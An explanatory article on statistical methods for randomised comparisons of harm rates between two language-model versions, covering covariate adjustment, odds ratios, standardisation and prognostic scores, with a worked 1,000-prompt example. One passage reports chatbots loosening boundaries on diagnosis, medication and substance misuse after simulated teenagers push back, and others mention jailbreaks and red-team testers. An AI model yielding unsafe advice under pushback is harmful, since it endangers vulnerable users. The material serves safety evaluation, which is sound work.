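# Covariate adjustment and odds ratios in randomised comparisons of harm rates between two model versions

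## Randomly assigning prompts to two model versions

In a randomised experiment, covariate adjustment uses facts that researchers knew before the random assignment, such as a patient's age, to estimate a treatment's effect more precisely. The odds ratio is one of several measures of that effect when the outcome is yes or no. Statisticians have studied both mainly for clinical trials, but the same questions come up when an AI developer asks whether a new version of a language model gives harmful responses less often than the previous one.

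The developer compares the two versions' harm rates. A harm rate is the share of a model's responses to a set of prompts that a judge, either a person or another AI model, marks as harmful. Two runs of the same model on the same prompts will often give slightly different harm rates, because models write their responses partly at random and judges are not fully consistent. Evaluation pipelines often ignore this and treat a model as a deterministic function, which *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticises. A gap between two versions may reflect a real change in behaviour, chance, or one version being given prompts more likely to draw harmful responses. Random assignment rules out any systematic difference in the prompts and lets the developer work out how large a gap chance alone would produce.

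### The experiment and the clinical trial

The team starts with a suite, the set of prompts for a safety evaluation, ideally drawn at random from a larger pool. A random number generator assigns each prompt to either the old version or the new one, which then writes a response. The judge, who should not know which version wrote the response, marks it harmful or harmless. The prompts assigned to one version form an arm, and the team compares the harm rates of the two arms.

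The comparison is set up like a drug trial. Prompts take the place of patients, model versions the place of treatments, and the judge's mark the place of an outcome such as death within 30 days. Just as patients enter a trial with different prognoses, prompts differ in difficulty, which is how likely they are to draw a harmful response whichever version answers. A request for a bread recipe has almost no difficulty, while a jailbreak, a prompt built to get round a model's safety training, may have a great deal. Trials also record baseline covariates, which are demographic facts, disease characteristics and anything else that researchers collect before randomisation (US Food and Drug Administration guidance, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products*, 2023). For a prompt, these might be its topic, its language or the way earlier models handled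 it.

Randomisation also gives the same protection. Suppose a team compared the old version's record in September with the new version's record in November. If users had discovered a new jailbreak in October, the new version would look worse for a reason unrelated to its training. Statisticians call this confounding. Morris, Walker and colleagues (2021) point out in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* that confounding does not affect a properly randomised trial. One arm may still end up with sicker patients, but only by chance, which the usual measures of uncertainty already allow for.

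Prompts differ from patients in one important way: the same prompt can go to both versions and is unchanged afterwards, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and go without it over the same month. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a GPT model in place of survey respondents, lists the ability to observe the same subject under any treatment among the biggest advantages of simulated subjects. Safety evaluations also give the same prompts to several models. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 questions to each of four chatbots, evaluated all 888 responses, and found rates of unsafe responses between 5% and 13%. For a fixed list of prompts, a paired design, in which both versions answer every prompt, is normally more precise than splitting the prompts between versions, so a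 team that splits them needs a reason.

### When teams assign at random all the same

The plainest reason to assign prompts at random is that in live traffic a user sees and reacts to only one answer. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose a halfway arrangement in which both models prepare a reply, the system picks one at random to show, and the user rates it. They note that users may find it difficult to rank two replies side by side when the replies are long or the exchange runs over several turns. If the outcome is harm, a judge could also mark the unseen reply, but we still wouldn't know what the user would have done after reading it, just as a trial doesn't show how a patient would have fared on the other treatment.

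Conversations raise that problem even in the laboratory, because each message from the user responds to what the model has just written. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. At least when the chatbots had no special instructions about teenage users, failures to respect boundaries on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in more than 80% of them after the teenager pushed back on an answer. The user's replies therefore matter a good deal, and a team that replays an old log gives the new version objections to an answer it never gave. The team can avoid this by using simulated users, but it then has to trust the simulation.

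Human testers add another difficulty because they learn. A tester who has found a way to break the first model will try it at once on the second, making the second look weaker than it is. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early experiment that randomly assigned testers to one of four types of model, one baseline and three with different safety interventions. The testers, who did not know which type they had, were asked to make the assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. They wrote their own prompts, so a tester's skill played much of the role that prompt difficulty plays in a fixed suite.

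A team with 1,000 prompts and money for 1,000 human gradings can split the prompts between the versions or grade both versions' answers to 500 of them. The two designs cost the same, so cost alone is a weak reason to split. Splitting makes more sense when the team wants to try every prompt at least once, for example to catch failures on unusual topics, or when a grader who has just read one version's answer would judge the other's differently.

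### The GitHub Copilot experiments

Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (November 2026) reports a series of live experiments on the models that suggest edits to programmers as they type. For each experiment, Microsoft randomly selected a small fraction of eligible users of its VS Code editor and assigned them in equal proportions to the conditions under comparison. Most experiments ran for at least seven days, and the shortest ran for five. Apart from the model or editor software under test, the configuration was the same in every arm. Microsoft also checked that each arm had received its intended share of users, which is a simple way to detect a broken randomiser.

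The unit here is the user, not the prompt. One programmer sees many suggestions, which are not independent of each other, so Microsoft averaged most outcomes within each user before comparing arms. The outcomes were suggestions shown, accepted, dismissed or ignored, the amount of accepted code that users kept, repeat use, speed, and the number of tokens (word fragments) processed. None of these measures harm, but a safety team could keep the same assignment and use an outcome that does, such as whether a judge finds that a suggestion introduced a security flaw.

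In the first phase, a model that merged two of the system's three editing tasks cut the time to display a suggestion by 6.77% (±1.98). Dismissed suggestions per user rose by 16.0% (±19.1), which Microsoft counts as no statistically significant regression. Microsoft adds that a lack of significance does not establish that two models are equivalent, and it also considered the width of the intervals before deployment. That caution would matter more if the outcome were harm, because an interval from a 3% fall to a 35% rise is compatible with a considerably worse version.

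Microsoft also acknowledges a weakness that any team choosing among many versions will share. It tried 24 candidate models over two phases and reported its final effects from the same experiments it used to pick the winners. The winning candidate has usually had some luck, so its measured effect tends to look better than its true effect.

### A running example with 1,000 prompts

An invented example will serve from here on. A suite holds 1,000 prompts, 500 easy and 500 hard. Under the old version 2% of responses to easy prompts are harmful, and 50% of responses to hard ones. The new version brings these down to about 0.5% and 20%. The team assigns 500 prompts at random to each version. Averaged over the easy and hard halves, the harm rate is 26% under the old version and about 10.25% under the new one. These are the results to expect on average:

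| Version | Harmful | Harmless | Harm rate | Odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 130 | 370 | 26% | 0.35 |
| New | about 51 | about 449 | about 10.25% | 0.11 |

We can calculate three effect measures from this table. The risk difference is the new version's harm rate minus the old version's, which is 10.25 − 26 = −15.75 percentage points. The risk ratio is the new version's harm rate divided by the old version's, which is 10.25 / 26, or about 0.39. The odds ratio is the new version's odds of harm divided by the old version's, or about 0.33. The odds for a harm rate p are p/(1−p), the number of harmful responses for every harmless one.

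A report could therefore announce, with equal accuracy, that the new version lowers the harm rate by 61% or that it lowers the odds of harm by 67%. The two figures would be much closer if harm were rare, since the odds of a 1% event are 0.0101 and dividing by the harmless share changes almost nothing. At a rate of 50% the odds are 1, twice the probability. (The odds ratio also has a second possible meaning once prompt difficulty enters the analysis, which needs a section to itself.)

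Results from real runs would vary around these figures because the sampled prompts, the responses and the assignment all vary. For example, random assignment will seldom put exactly 250 hard prompts in each arm, and a split of 242 and 258 would be quite ordinary. If the team repeated the entire experiment thousands of times and recorded the risk difference each time, the standard deviation of those differences would be the standard error.

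A single experiment is enough to estimate the standard error of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for language model evaluations. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error of one arm's rate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of prompts in the arm. This gives √(0.26 × 0.74 / 500) ≈ 0.020 for the old version and √(0.1025 × 0.8975 / 500) ≈ 0.014 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

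A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here that is 4.7 points, so the interval runs from a fall of 11.1 points to a fall of 20.4. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference.

The width of the interval hardly matters with an effect this large, because the whole interval is far from zero. It would matter if the new version's harm rate had only fallen to 22%. The same 1,000 prompts would then show a fall of 4 points, give or take 5.3, and the team could not tell a modest improvement from none. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many prompts, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number.

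The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent draws, and safety suites often break that assumption by including many rewordings of one request. Mock and colleagues, for instance, built 983 variants from 106 scenarios. Rewordings tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

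This calculation does not use the difficulty of the prompts, so it leaves some available information unused. That is still legitimate, and the FDA accepts an unadjusted analysis as the primary analysis of a drug trial.

### What the comparison estimates

A figure of −15.75 points is hard to interpret until the team has decided exactly what the analysis should estimate, which trial statisticians call the estimand. According to the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an estimand describes how outcomes across a whole population would differ between treatments if the same people could receive both. To define one, the team must specify the treatments, the population, the outcome variable, the summary that compares the treatments, and a rule for handling events after treatment begins that interfere with the outcome.

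Each of these has a counterpart for model versions. The treatment is the version together with its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its sampling settings and any filters around it. An interfering event might be a filter that blocks a response before the user sees it. A team can measure the product by counting the blocked response as harmless, or measure the model by having the judge read the response anyway.

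The measured harm rates depend on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the harm rates in the example are the true ones, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses but also flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured rates become 27.1% and 13.7%. The risk difference shrinks from 15.75 points to 13.4, and the risk ratio changes proportionally more, rising from 0.39 to 0.51, because false alarms make up a larger share of the lower rate.

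The population takes the most thought, because a team may want to know how the versions compare on exactly these 1,000 prompts or on the wider population from which they came. Miller's formulas are for the wider population and treat the questions as draws from a hypothetical, unseen "super-population". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the two targets. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions and generalised accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalised accuracy have to be wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly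 in the wider population.

This distinction matters less in the randomised comparison than when one version answers every prompt. If the old version alone answered all 1,000 prompts in the running example, the 95% interval for its harm rate would be ±2.7 points for the wider population and ±2.3 for the fixed suite. The randomised comparison gives nearly equal intervals, ±4.7 points for the wider population and ±4.6 for the fixed suite. Each version answers only half the suite, so even if we care only about these 1,000 prompts, the result still depends on which half each version happened to get.

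No interval accounts for a suite drawn from the wrong population. Safety teams deliberately include many hard prompts, because easy ones seldom reveal anything. If hard prompts made up 1% of real traffic, rather than half as in the suite, the old version's harm rate would be about 2.5% and the new version's about 0.7%. The fall would be 1.8 points instead of 15.75, even though both versions behaved the same as before on every prompt.

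## How adjusting for prompt difficulty removes noise

Random assignment gives the two arms the same mix of easy and hard prompts only on average. In the running example, the number of hard prompts assigned to the old version has a standard deviation of about 8 across random assignments. If the old version gets 258 hard prompts and the new one gets 242, the expected harm rates are 26.8% and 9.9%. The harm rate then appears to fall by 16.8 percentage points instead of 15.75 because the new version got slightly easier prompts.

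The 95% interval of ±4.7 points already allows for chance imbalances of this kind. But the team knows which prompts are hard, so it can see whether the draw split them evenly between the two versions. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, remarks that after a badly unbalanced draw it is "hardly reassuring" to hear that the simple difference is right on average over all possible draws.

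The remedy is to compare the two versions separately on easy and hard prompts. The harm rate falls by 1.5 points among easy prompts and by 30 points among hard ones. Half the suite is easy and half is hard, so the overall fall is the average of the two, 15.75 points, whichever arm received the extra hard prompts. Statisticians call this post-stratification. It works well with a simple label, and regression extends it to covariates with many values.

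### What adjustment can and cannot remove

Score a harmful response as 1 and a harmless one as 0. The outcomes in an arm then vary for two reasons. Some prompts are more likely than others to draw harm, and a single prompt can draw a harmful response on one run and a harmless one on the next. The law of total variance splits the variance of the outcomes into these two parts:

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

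Here Y is the outcome, p is a prompt's own probability of drawing a harmful response from the version in question, and E means the average over prompts. The first term is the variation between responses to the same prompt. It is largest when p is near 50%, where the outcome is like a coin toss and nothing the team knows about the prompt will predict how the coin lands. The second term is the variation between prompts. In the running example the split looks like this:

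| Version | Total variance | Between responses to the same prompt | Between prompts | Share between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.1924 | 0.1348 | 0.0576 | 30% |
| New | 0.0920 | 0.0825 | 0.0095 | 10% |

A covariate can remove only variation that it predicts, so the last column is an upper limit. The easy/hard label reaches that limit here because every hard prompt in the example is equally hard, which would not be true of a real suite. Suppose instead that the old version had a 10% chance of responding harmfully to each prompt in one half of the hard set and a 90% chance for each prompt in the other half. Its overall harm rate would still be 26%, and the label would still explain 30% of the variance, but differences between prompts would now account for 72%. A difficulty score, which predicts the difficulty of each prompt separately (the next section covers how to build one),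 could remove some of the variance that the label does not explain.

The covariate must also be something that the choice of version cannot affect. The FDA repeats an older warning against adjusting for anything measured after randomisation, which includes response length. Long answers may be harmful more often, so if the new version is safer partly because it gives shorter answers, adjusting for length would hide part of the improvement.

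### Linear adjustment and the 1 − R² rule

Lin explains linear adjustment with a problem from botany. In the 1930s a researcher wanted to know the average surface area of a plant's leaves. Measuring a leaf's area took a long time but weighing it was quick, so the researcher weighed every leaf and measured the area of only a small sample. If the sampled leaves were lighter than average, their areas were probably smaller than average too, and the researcher could correct the estimate upwards. In a comparison of model versions, each arm is like the sample of measured leaves, because the team sees that version's responses to only half the suite. Prompt difficulty is like leaf weight, because the team knows it for every prompt.

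Correcting both arms in this way gives an adjusted difference:

adjusted difference = (Ȳ_new − Ȳ_old) − θ(X̄_new − X̄_old)

The first bracket is the measured difference in harm rates, the second is the imbalance in the covariate, and θ is how much the harm rate rises per unit of the covariate. If the team scores easy prompts 0 and hard prompts 1, θ is the gap between the harm rates on hard and easy prompts. That gap is 48 points under the old version and 19.5 under the new one, or 33.75 on average. In the unlucky draw, hard prompts made up 48.4% of the new version's arm and 51.6% of the old version's, an imbalance of 3.2 points. The correction is 0.3375 × 3.2, or about 1.08 points, which reduces the apparent fall from 16.8 points to 15.75.

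Ordinary least squares regression does all this in one step. The team regresses the outcome on the arm and the covariate, and the coefficient on the arm is the adjusted difference.

To see how much precision this buys, write D for the measured difference in harm rates and B for the imbalance. Over repeated random draws, the variance of D − θB is

Var(D) − 2θ Cov(D, B) + θ² Var(B)

The variance of D − θB is smallest when θ = Cov(D, B) / Var(B). The remaining variance is then Var(D) × (1 − R²), where R² is the squared correlation between D and B. If the arms are of equal size, the sample is large and the covariate has the same slope in both arms, R² is also the share of the within-arm variance that the covariate explains.

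Adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − R² and the width of the interval by the square root of that. The label in the example has an R² of 0.20, which falls between the 30% for the old version and the 10% for the new one, so the adjusted interval is √0.80, or about 0.89, times as wide as the unadjusted one. Because of the square root, a covariate with a modest R² narrows the interval only slightly. An R² of 0.10 narrows it by about 5%, and halving the interval would take an R² of 0.75.

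The rule is approximate, as a stroke trial shows. *Improving precision by adjusting for prognostic baseline variables in randomized trials* (Steingrimsson, Hanley and Rosenblum, 2017) reanalyses data from 491 patients in CLEAR III, a trial of a clot-dissolving drug for bleeding in the brain. It adjusts for age, two measures of the size of the bleed and two clinical scores of severity, which together had an R² of about 0.35. The rule predicts intervals 19% narrower, but they were 10% narrower for disability and 17% narrower for survival.

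In 10,000 simulated trials that mimicked the data, adjustment gave the same statistical power with 29% fewer patients. When the covariates were simulated to be unrelated to the outcome, adjustment required about 1% more patients than no adjustment. A poor choice of covariate therefore reduces power only slightly, provided the team uses only a few covariates.

Technology companies use linear adjustment under the name CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data). The covariate is usually the same measurement taken on the same user before the experiment. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, report that CUPED cut the variance by about 50% on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which improves precision as much as doubling the number of users.

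Earlier measurements of the outcome seem to be unusually good covariates. Lin cites a review of eight social experiments in which R² exceeded 0.3 only when the covariates included an earlier value of the outcome and the outcome was a standardised test score or Medicaid costs. The nearest equivalent for a prompt is how earlier models responded to it.

### Freedman's objections and Lin's reply

In 2008 the Berkeley statistician David Freedman published a series of papers criticising the use of regression in experiments. He warned in the abstract of the first, *On regression adjustments to experimental data*, that "almost anything can happen" because randomisation does not justify the models.

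Freedman's benchmark was a framework that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923. In it, each subject has one fixed outcome under each treatment, the experimenter sees only one of them, and random assignment is the only source of chance. Here the subjects are prompts, and a prompt's two outcomes are the marks that the two versions' responses would have received in this run. Neyman's framework allows the treatment to affect each subject differently. The usual regression assumes that the treatment has the same effect on every subject and that the outcome changes linearly with the covariate, and random assignment does not make either assumption true.

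*On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* (Freedman, 2008) shows that regression adjustment introduces a small bias and can make the estimate less precise. The standard errors that regression software prints can also be wrong, however large the sample.

One of Freedman's examples compares two of the three treatments in an experiment with n subjects. The true variance of the adjusted difference is 6/n, but the usual formula gives 8/n, which would make a team too cautious. If the outcomes in the third group become less spread out, the true variance is still 6/n but the formula gives 5/n, which would make the team overconfident.

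Many readers took Freedman's critique as a case against adjustment. Lin wrote on the World Bank's blog Development Impact that it had strongly influenced discussions of method in political science and criminology. Lin's paper accepts Freedman's mathematics but argues that in large enough samples the problems are either minor or easy to fix.

The loss of precision comes from using one slope for both arms. In the running example, the right slope is 48 points for the old version and 19.5 for the new one, but the usual regression uses 33.75 for both, so it corrects the old version's harm rate too little and the new version's too much. When the arms are the same size, the two errors cancel, as Lin notes. In the unlucky draw above, the right corrections are 0.77 and 0.31 points, which add up to 1.08. The regression corrects each arm by 0.54 points, which gives the same total.

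The errors do not cancel when the arms are unequal. Suppose a cautious team sends only 100 of the 1,000 prompts to the new version, and 55 of those are hard, leaving the other arm with 445 hard prompts out of 900, or 49.4%. Correcting each arm with its own slope changes the measured difference by 1.2 points. The usual regression changes it by 2.5 points, because its single slope now comes mostly from the old version's data and is about 45 points. That overshoots by 1.3 points, about the same as the 1.2-point error without adjustment, so the team gains nothing from adjusting.

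Lin's solution is to add an interaction between arm and covariate to the regression, which gives each arm its own slope. The analyst first subtracts the suite's average from the covariate so that the coefficient on the arm still measures the average effect. In large samples, this estimate is at least as precise as the unadjusted difference, even if the true relationship is far from linear.

Lin tested regression adjustment on 1,000 simulated subjects for whom the covariate predicted the treatment effect much better than it predicted the outcome, a bad case for adjustment. When 75% of subjects went to one arm, the usual regression raised the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.093 to 0.171, while the version with interactions lowered it to 0.081. With equal arms, both regressions lowered it from 0.053 to 0.047.

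Such failures happen in practice, though rarely. One common form of CUPED also estimates a single slope from everyone in the experiment. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

The second repair is to the standard errors. The usual formula assumes that all outcomes are equally noisy, but under the old version the variance of a harm outcome is 0.02 for an easy prompt and 0.25 for a hard one. The Huber-White or "sandwich" standard error instead uses the actual size of each prediction error. Lin shows that in large samples it is either right or slightly too large.

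Zhang and colleagues checked this on real data by simulating experiments with no true effect, in which 5% of tests should give a false alarm. With arms of equal size, both formulas gave false alarms in about 3.9% of tests. When three-quarters of users received the treatment, the rate was 4.6% with the sandwich formula and 6.8% with the usual one. Consistent with these results, the FDA accepts the usual standard errors in a two-arm trial with arms of equal size and recommends that companies consider robust ones in other cases.

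The bias matters least, because it shrinks in proportion to the number of subjects, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number. In a Canadian experiment on student grades with just 157 men, Lin estimated a bias of 0.0002 grade points against a standard error of 0.146.

When a team compares three or more versions at once, a single slope is not safe even if the arms are equal in size. Giving each version its own slope solves that problem, but the team must also measure each arm's imbalance against the average difficulty of the whole suite. Zhang and colleagues tried using the average of only the two arms being compared, with the ordinary variance formula and half of all users in a third arm. The false alarm rate was 18.5%, compared with 4.2% when they used the average across all users.

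Part of Freedman's criticism still holds, because an analyst who tries several covariates and reports the most flattering result can make almost any new version look safer, and readers of the final figure can't tell. Lin agrees with Freedman that researchers should present the plain rates first, since the unadjusted difference clearly didn't come from such a search. To guard against the problem, the FDA has companies specify the whole procedure before anyone sees results by treatment group. A safety team can do the same by writing down the difficulty label and the regression before the judge's marks come in.

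### Standardisation for yes-or-no outcomes

Linear regression is a valid way to estimate a difference in harm rates. But a straight line fitted to a detailed difficulty score can predict a harm probability of −3% or 108%, and a model that fits badly removes less noise. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* describes a broader family of methods that includes Lin's regression and also allows curved relationships. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds and so keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 100%.

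*Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Moore and van der Laan, 2007) argues that after fitting a logistic regression, the analyst has to average the model's predictions over the covariates to recover the effect on the whole population. Statisticians call this step standardisation or g-computation. According to Moore and van der Laan, investigators had generally stayed with the unadjusted estimate because the literature, which missed this step, suggested that logistic adjustment was less efficient.

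The FDA's guidance of May 2023 sets out the method in six steps. Applied to the running example, they are:

1. Fit a logistic regression, with an intercept, of the outcome on the version and the easy/hard label, using all 1,000 responses.
2. For every prompt, including those that the old version answered, predict the probability of harm under the new version. This is about 0.5% for easy prompts and 20% for hard ones.
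3. Average these predictions over all 1,000 prompts, which gives 10.25%.
4. For every prompt, predict the probability of harm under the old version. This is 2% for easy prompts and 50% for hard ones.
5. Average these predictions over all 1,000 prompts, which gives 26%.
6. Compare the two averages. The difference is −15.75 points, and the same two numbers also give a risk ratio or an odds ratio.

The averaging in steps 3 and 5 removes the chance imbalance because both averages use the same 500 easy and 500 hard prompts, regardless of which arm received more hard ones. The coefficient on the version in the step 1 regression also gives an odds ratio, but that odds ratio compares the versions on prompts of equal difficulty and generally differs from the one in step 6 (a later section explains why).

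Van Lancker, Bretz and Dukes (2023), in *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, recommend a variant that fits a separate logistic regression in each arm. This lets the effect of difficulty differ between the two versions, much as Lin's interactions do. It also lets one analyst model the old version's responses without seeing the new version's, which makes it harder to choose a model that gives a preferred result.

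The variant gives exactly the same answer as post-stratification and Lin's regression when the only covariate is an easy/hard label. The choice between methods starts to matter when the team has a detailed score or several covariates.

### Why a wrong model still gives a valid answer

The FDA's model assumes that changing the version multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor for every prompt. That is nearly true in the running example, where the factor is about a quarter for both kinds of prompt, but a team has no reason to expect it in general. Standardisation doesn't depend on this assumption. *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* (Freedman, 2008), one of the two papers the FDA cites for the six steps, proves that the averaged predictions converge on the right answer even when the model is wrong.

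Fitting a logistic regression means choosing the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. When the model includes an intercept and a term for the version, the average predicted probability within each arm exactly equals that arm's observed harm rate. If 10.25% of the new version's responses were harmful, the predictions for the prompts in its arm average 10.25%, however badly the model describes individual prompts. For example, in an arm split evenly between easy and hard prompts, the model might wrongly predict 5% for the easy ones and 15.5% for the hard ones, and the errors would cancel.

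In a large experiment, random assignment gives both arms nearly the same mix of prompts. The average prediction for the new version over the whole suite is therefore close to the average over its own arm, which equals the observed harm rate there. That observed rate is a good estimate of the rate the new version would have had on every prompt. The same reasoning applies to the old version.

Freedman illustrated the result with simulated experiments in which the outcomes did not follow a logistic model. With 5,000 subjects, the standardised estimates of the difference in log odds averaged 0.937, and the true difference was 0.939.

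The proof covers only models that meet the condition about averages. Probit regression, which is similar to logistic regression but uses the normal distribution, matches weighted averages instead of simple ones. Freedman concluded that standardising from a probit model would probably leave some bias even in large samples, although numerical calculations suggested the bias was small.

Van Lancker and colleagues note that, when the models are right, standardisation has the smallest possible large-sample variance among estimators that rely only on randomisation. If the models are wrong, the estimate is still valid but may be less precise because some removable noise remains. Freedman was nevertheless sceptical of modelling and advised researchers to do "Cross-tabulation before regression".

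### The gain in the running example

The bootstrap is one sound way to get the standard error of a standardised estimate. The computer draws 1,000 prompts with replacement from the original ones, repeats all six steps, and does this many times to see how much the estimate varies. Van Lancker and colleagues warn against calculating the standard error from how much the 1,000 differences between each prompt's two predictions vary, because the predictions themselves come from noisy data. In the running example, that method would give an interval of ±0.9 points, which is far too narrow.

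Van Lancker and colleagues also give a formula for the variance of the estimate. Each prompt is given a value equal to its predicted effect, plus twice the prediction error if the new version answered it, or minus twice the prediction error if the old version did. The prediction error is the outcome minus its predicted probability. It is doubled because each arm has half the prompts but represents the whole suite. The variance of the estimate is the variance of these values divided by the number of prompts.

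Squaring the factor of two gives four, and each arm contributes half the prompts, so each arm's noise enters with a weight of two. With equal arms and a correct model, the variance of the adjusted risk difference is therefore

[2 E Var(Y₁|X) + 2 E Var(Y₀|X) + Var(effect given X)] / N

Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes under the new and old versions, X is the covariate, and N is the number of prompts in both arms together. The first two terms are the noise that remains among prompts with the same value of X. The third measures how much the effect varies between values of X. This variation adds noise because the suite is a sample, and another sample might have contained more of the hard prompts on which the new version improves most.

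Most of the numbers in this calculation come from the first table of this section. The noise terms are 2 × 0.0825 and 2 × 0.1348. The effect is −1.5 points for easy prompts and −30 points for hard ones, so its variance across prompts is 0.0203. These three terms add up to 0.455, and dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.13 points. The corresponding total without adjustment is 2 × 0.0920 + 2 × 0.1924, or 0.569.

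| Analysis | Variance × 1,000 | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.569 | 2.38 points | ±4.7 points |
| Adjusted for the easy/hard label | 0.455 | 2.13 points | ±4.2 points |

Adjustment removed 20% of the variance, as expected from the 1 − R² rule. The variance fell by 0.114/1,000, which is the amount that chance imbalance had contributed. A typical imbalance of 8 hard prompts moves the measured difference by about 1.07 percentage points, and 0.0107² ≈ 0.114/1,000. Without adjusting, the team would need about 1,250 prompts, or 25% more, to get the same interval.

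The extra precision would not be enough to show a difference in the previous section's example where the harm rate falls only to 22%. If that rate were the average of 1.5% on easy prompts and 42.5% on hard ones, adjustment would narrow the interval from ±5.3 points to ±4.5, so the interval around the 4-point fall would still include zero.

The team needs the third term of the formula only if it wants to draw conclusions about the wider population of prompts. For this suite alone, it can drop the term, and the adjusted interval is then ±4.1 points. Software can omit the term without the user noticing. Lin points out that the sandwich standard error for the regression with interactions leaves it out, because it treats the average of the covariate as fixed. Zhang and colleagues found the same omission when they sampled 10,000 users from a larger population, but it made little difference. When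 the sample was an eighth of the population, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.3% of the time, and a correction raised that to 95.0%.

The team could also prevent the imbalance by assigning exactly 250 hard prompts to each version. In a large experiment this stratified randomisation is about as precise as adjusting afterwards, but the analysis has to account for it. The ordinary formula would still give ±4.7 points when the true figure is about ±4.2, and the FDA warns that ignoring stratification tends to overstate the standard error. Stratification can balance only a few categories, so Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest combining it with standardisation, which can use whatever else the team knows about the prompts.

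## Building a difficulty score for each prompt

An easy/hard label does not capture every way that real prompts differ, but the team usually knows more about each one, such as its wording, its topic and how earlier versions responded to it. The team could enter these details in the regression as separate covariates. However, each covariate adds a coefficient to estimate, and drug regulators advise against using many. The alternative is to combine the details into a single difficulty score and adjust for that.

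### Prognostic covariate adjustment

Trial statisticians call such a number a prognostic score. Medicine already has many of them, including the Framingham score, which comes from regressions fitted to a large community study and predicts a person's cardiovascular risk. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, turned the practice into a general procedure called prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA. It has three steps:

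1. Train a model on past patients who received the control treatment, so that it predicts the outcome from baseline covariates. Any algorithm will do.
2. Use the model to score every patient in the new trial, in both arms. The score is the outcome it predicts for that patient under the control treatment.
3. Regress the trial outcome on the treatment, the score, any other covariates and their interactions with the treatment, and use sandwich standard errors.

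When this method is applied to prompts, the old version is the control treatment. Prompts that the old version or its predecessors answered in earlier evaluations take the place of past patients, and the score is the predicted probability that the old version will respond harmfully. The third step is Lin's regression from the previous section.

PROCOVA uses past results only to build the score. An alternative is to count them as part of the old version's arm, which drug researchers call historical borrowing. Schuler and colleagues point out that this cannot strictly control the rate of false alarms. In AI evaluations, a change of judge alone could distort the comparison. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the measured harm rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the judge's instructions. If the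 judge has changed since the past results were collected, PROCOVA's score predicts less well, but the comparison still uses new responses that one judge has marked in the same way.

Schuler and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PROCOVA has the lowest possible variance among practically all reasonable estimators that use the same covariates, if two conditions hold. The score must equal the expected outcome under the control treatment, given the covariates, and the treatment effect must be the same for everyone. A model trained on enough past data can come close to meeting the first condition. The second will not hold for harm rates, because a prompt with a 2% chance of drawing a harmful response cannot improve by 15.75 points. So a safety team can expect a good estimate from PROCOVA, but not necessarily the most precise one.

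Schuler and colleagues also give a formula for planning. With arms of equal size, the number of subjects needed with the score, as a share of the number needed without it, is at most

1 − (σ₀ρ₀ + σ₁ρ₁)² / [2(σ₀² + σ₁²)]

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the outcome under the old and new versions, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the score's correlations with those outcomes. If the two arms have the same values, the formula reduces to 1 − ρ², the 1 − R² rule. For the easy/hard label, σ₀ρ₀ is 0.24 and σ₁ρ₁ is 0.0975, so the formula gives 0.80, matching the 20% cut in variance calculated earlier.

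Schuler and colleagues cite "folk wisdom among biostatisticians" that a good prognostic model has an R² of 0.1 to 0.3. They tested a score, trained on 6,919 earlier patients, in a trial of a fatty acid supplement in 402 Alzheimer's patients. The score's correlation with the outcome in the historical data was 0.44, high enough to plan the trial with 321 patients instead of 402. When they reanalysed the actual trial, adjusting for 37 raw covariates narrowed the interval from ±2.02 to ±1.72 points on a cognitive scale, and adding the score narrowed it only slightly more, to ±1.69. A score helps most when it replaces a long list of covariates or captures patterns that a linear regression would miss.

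### What a poor score costs

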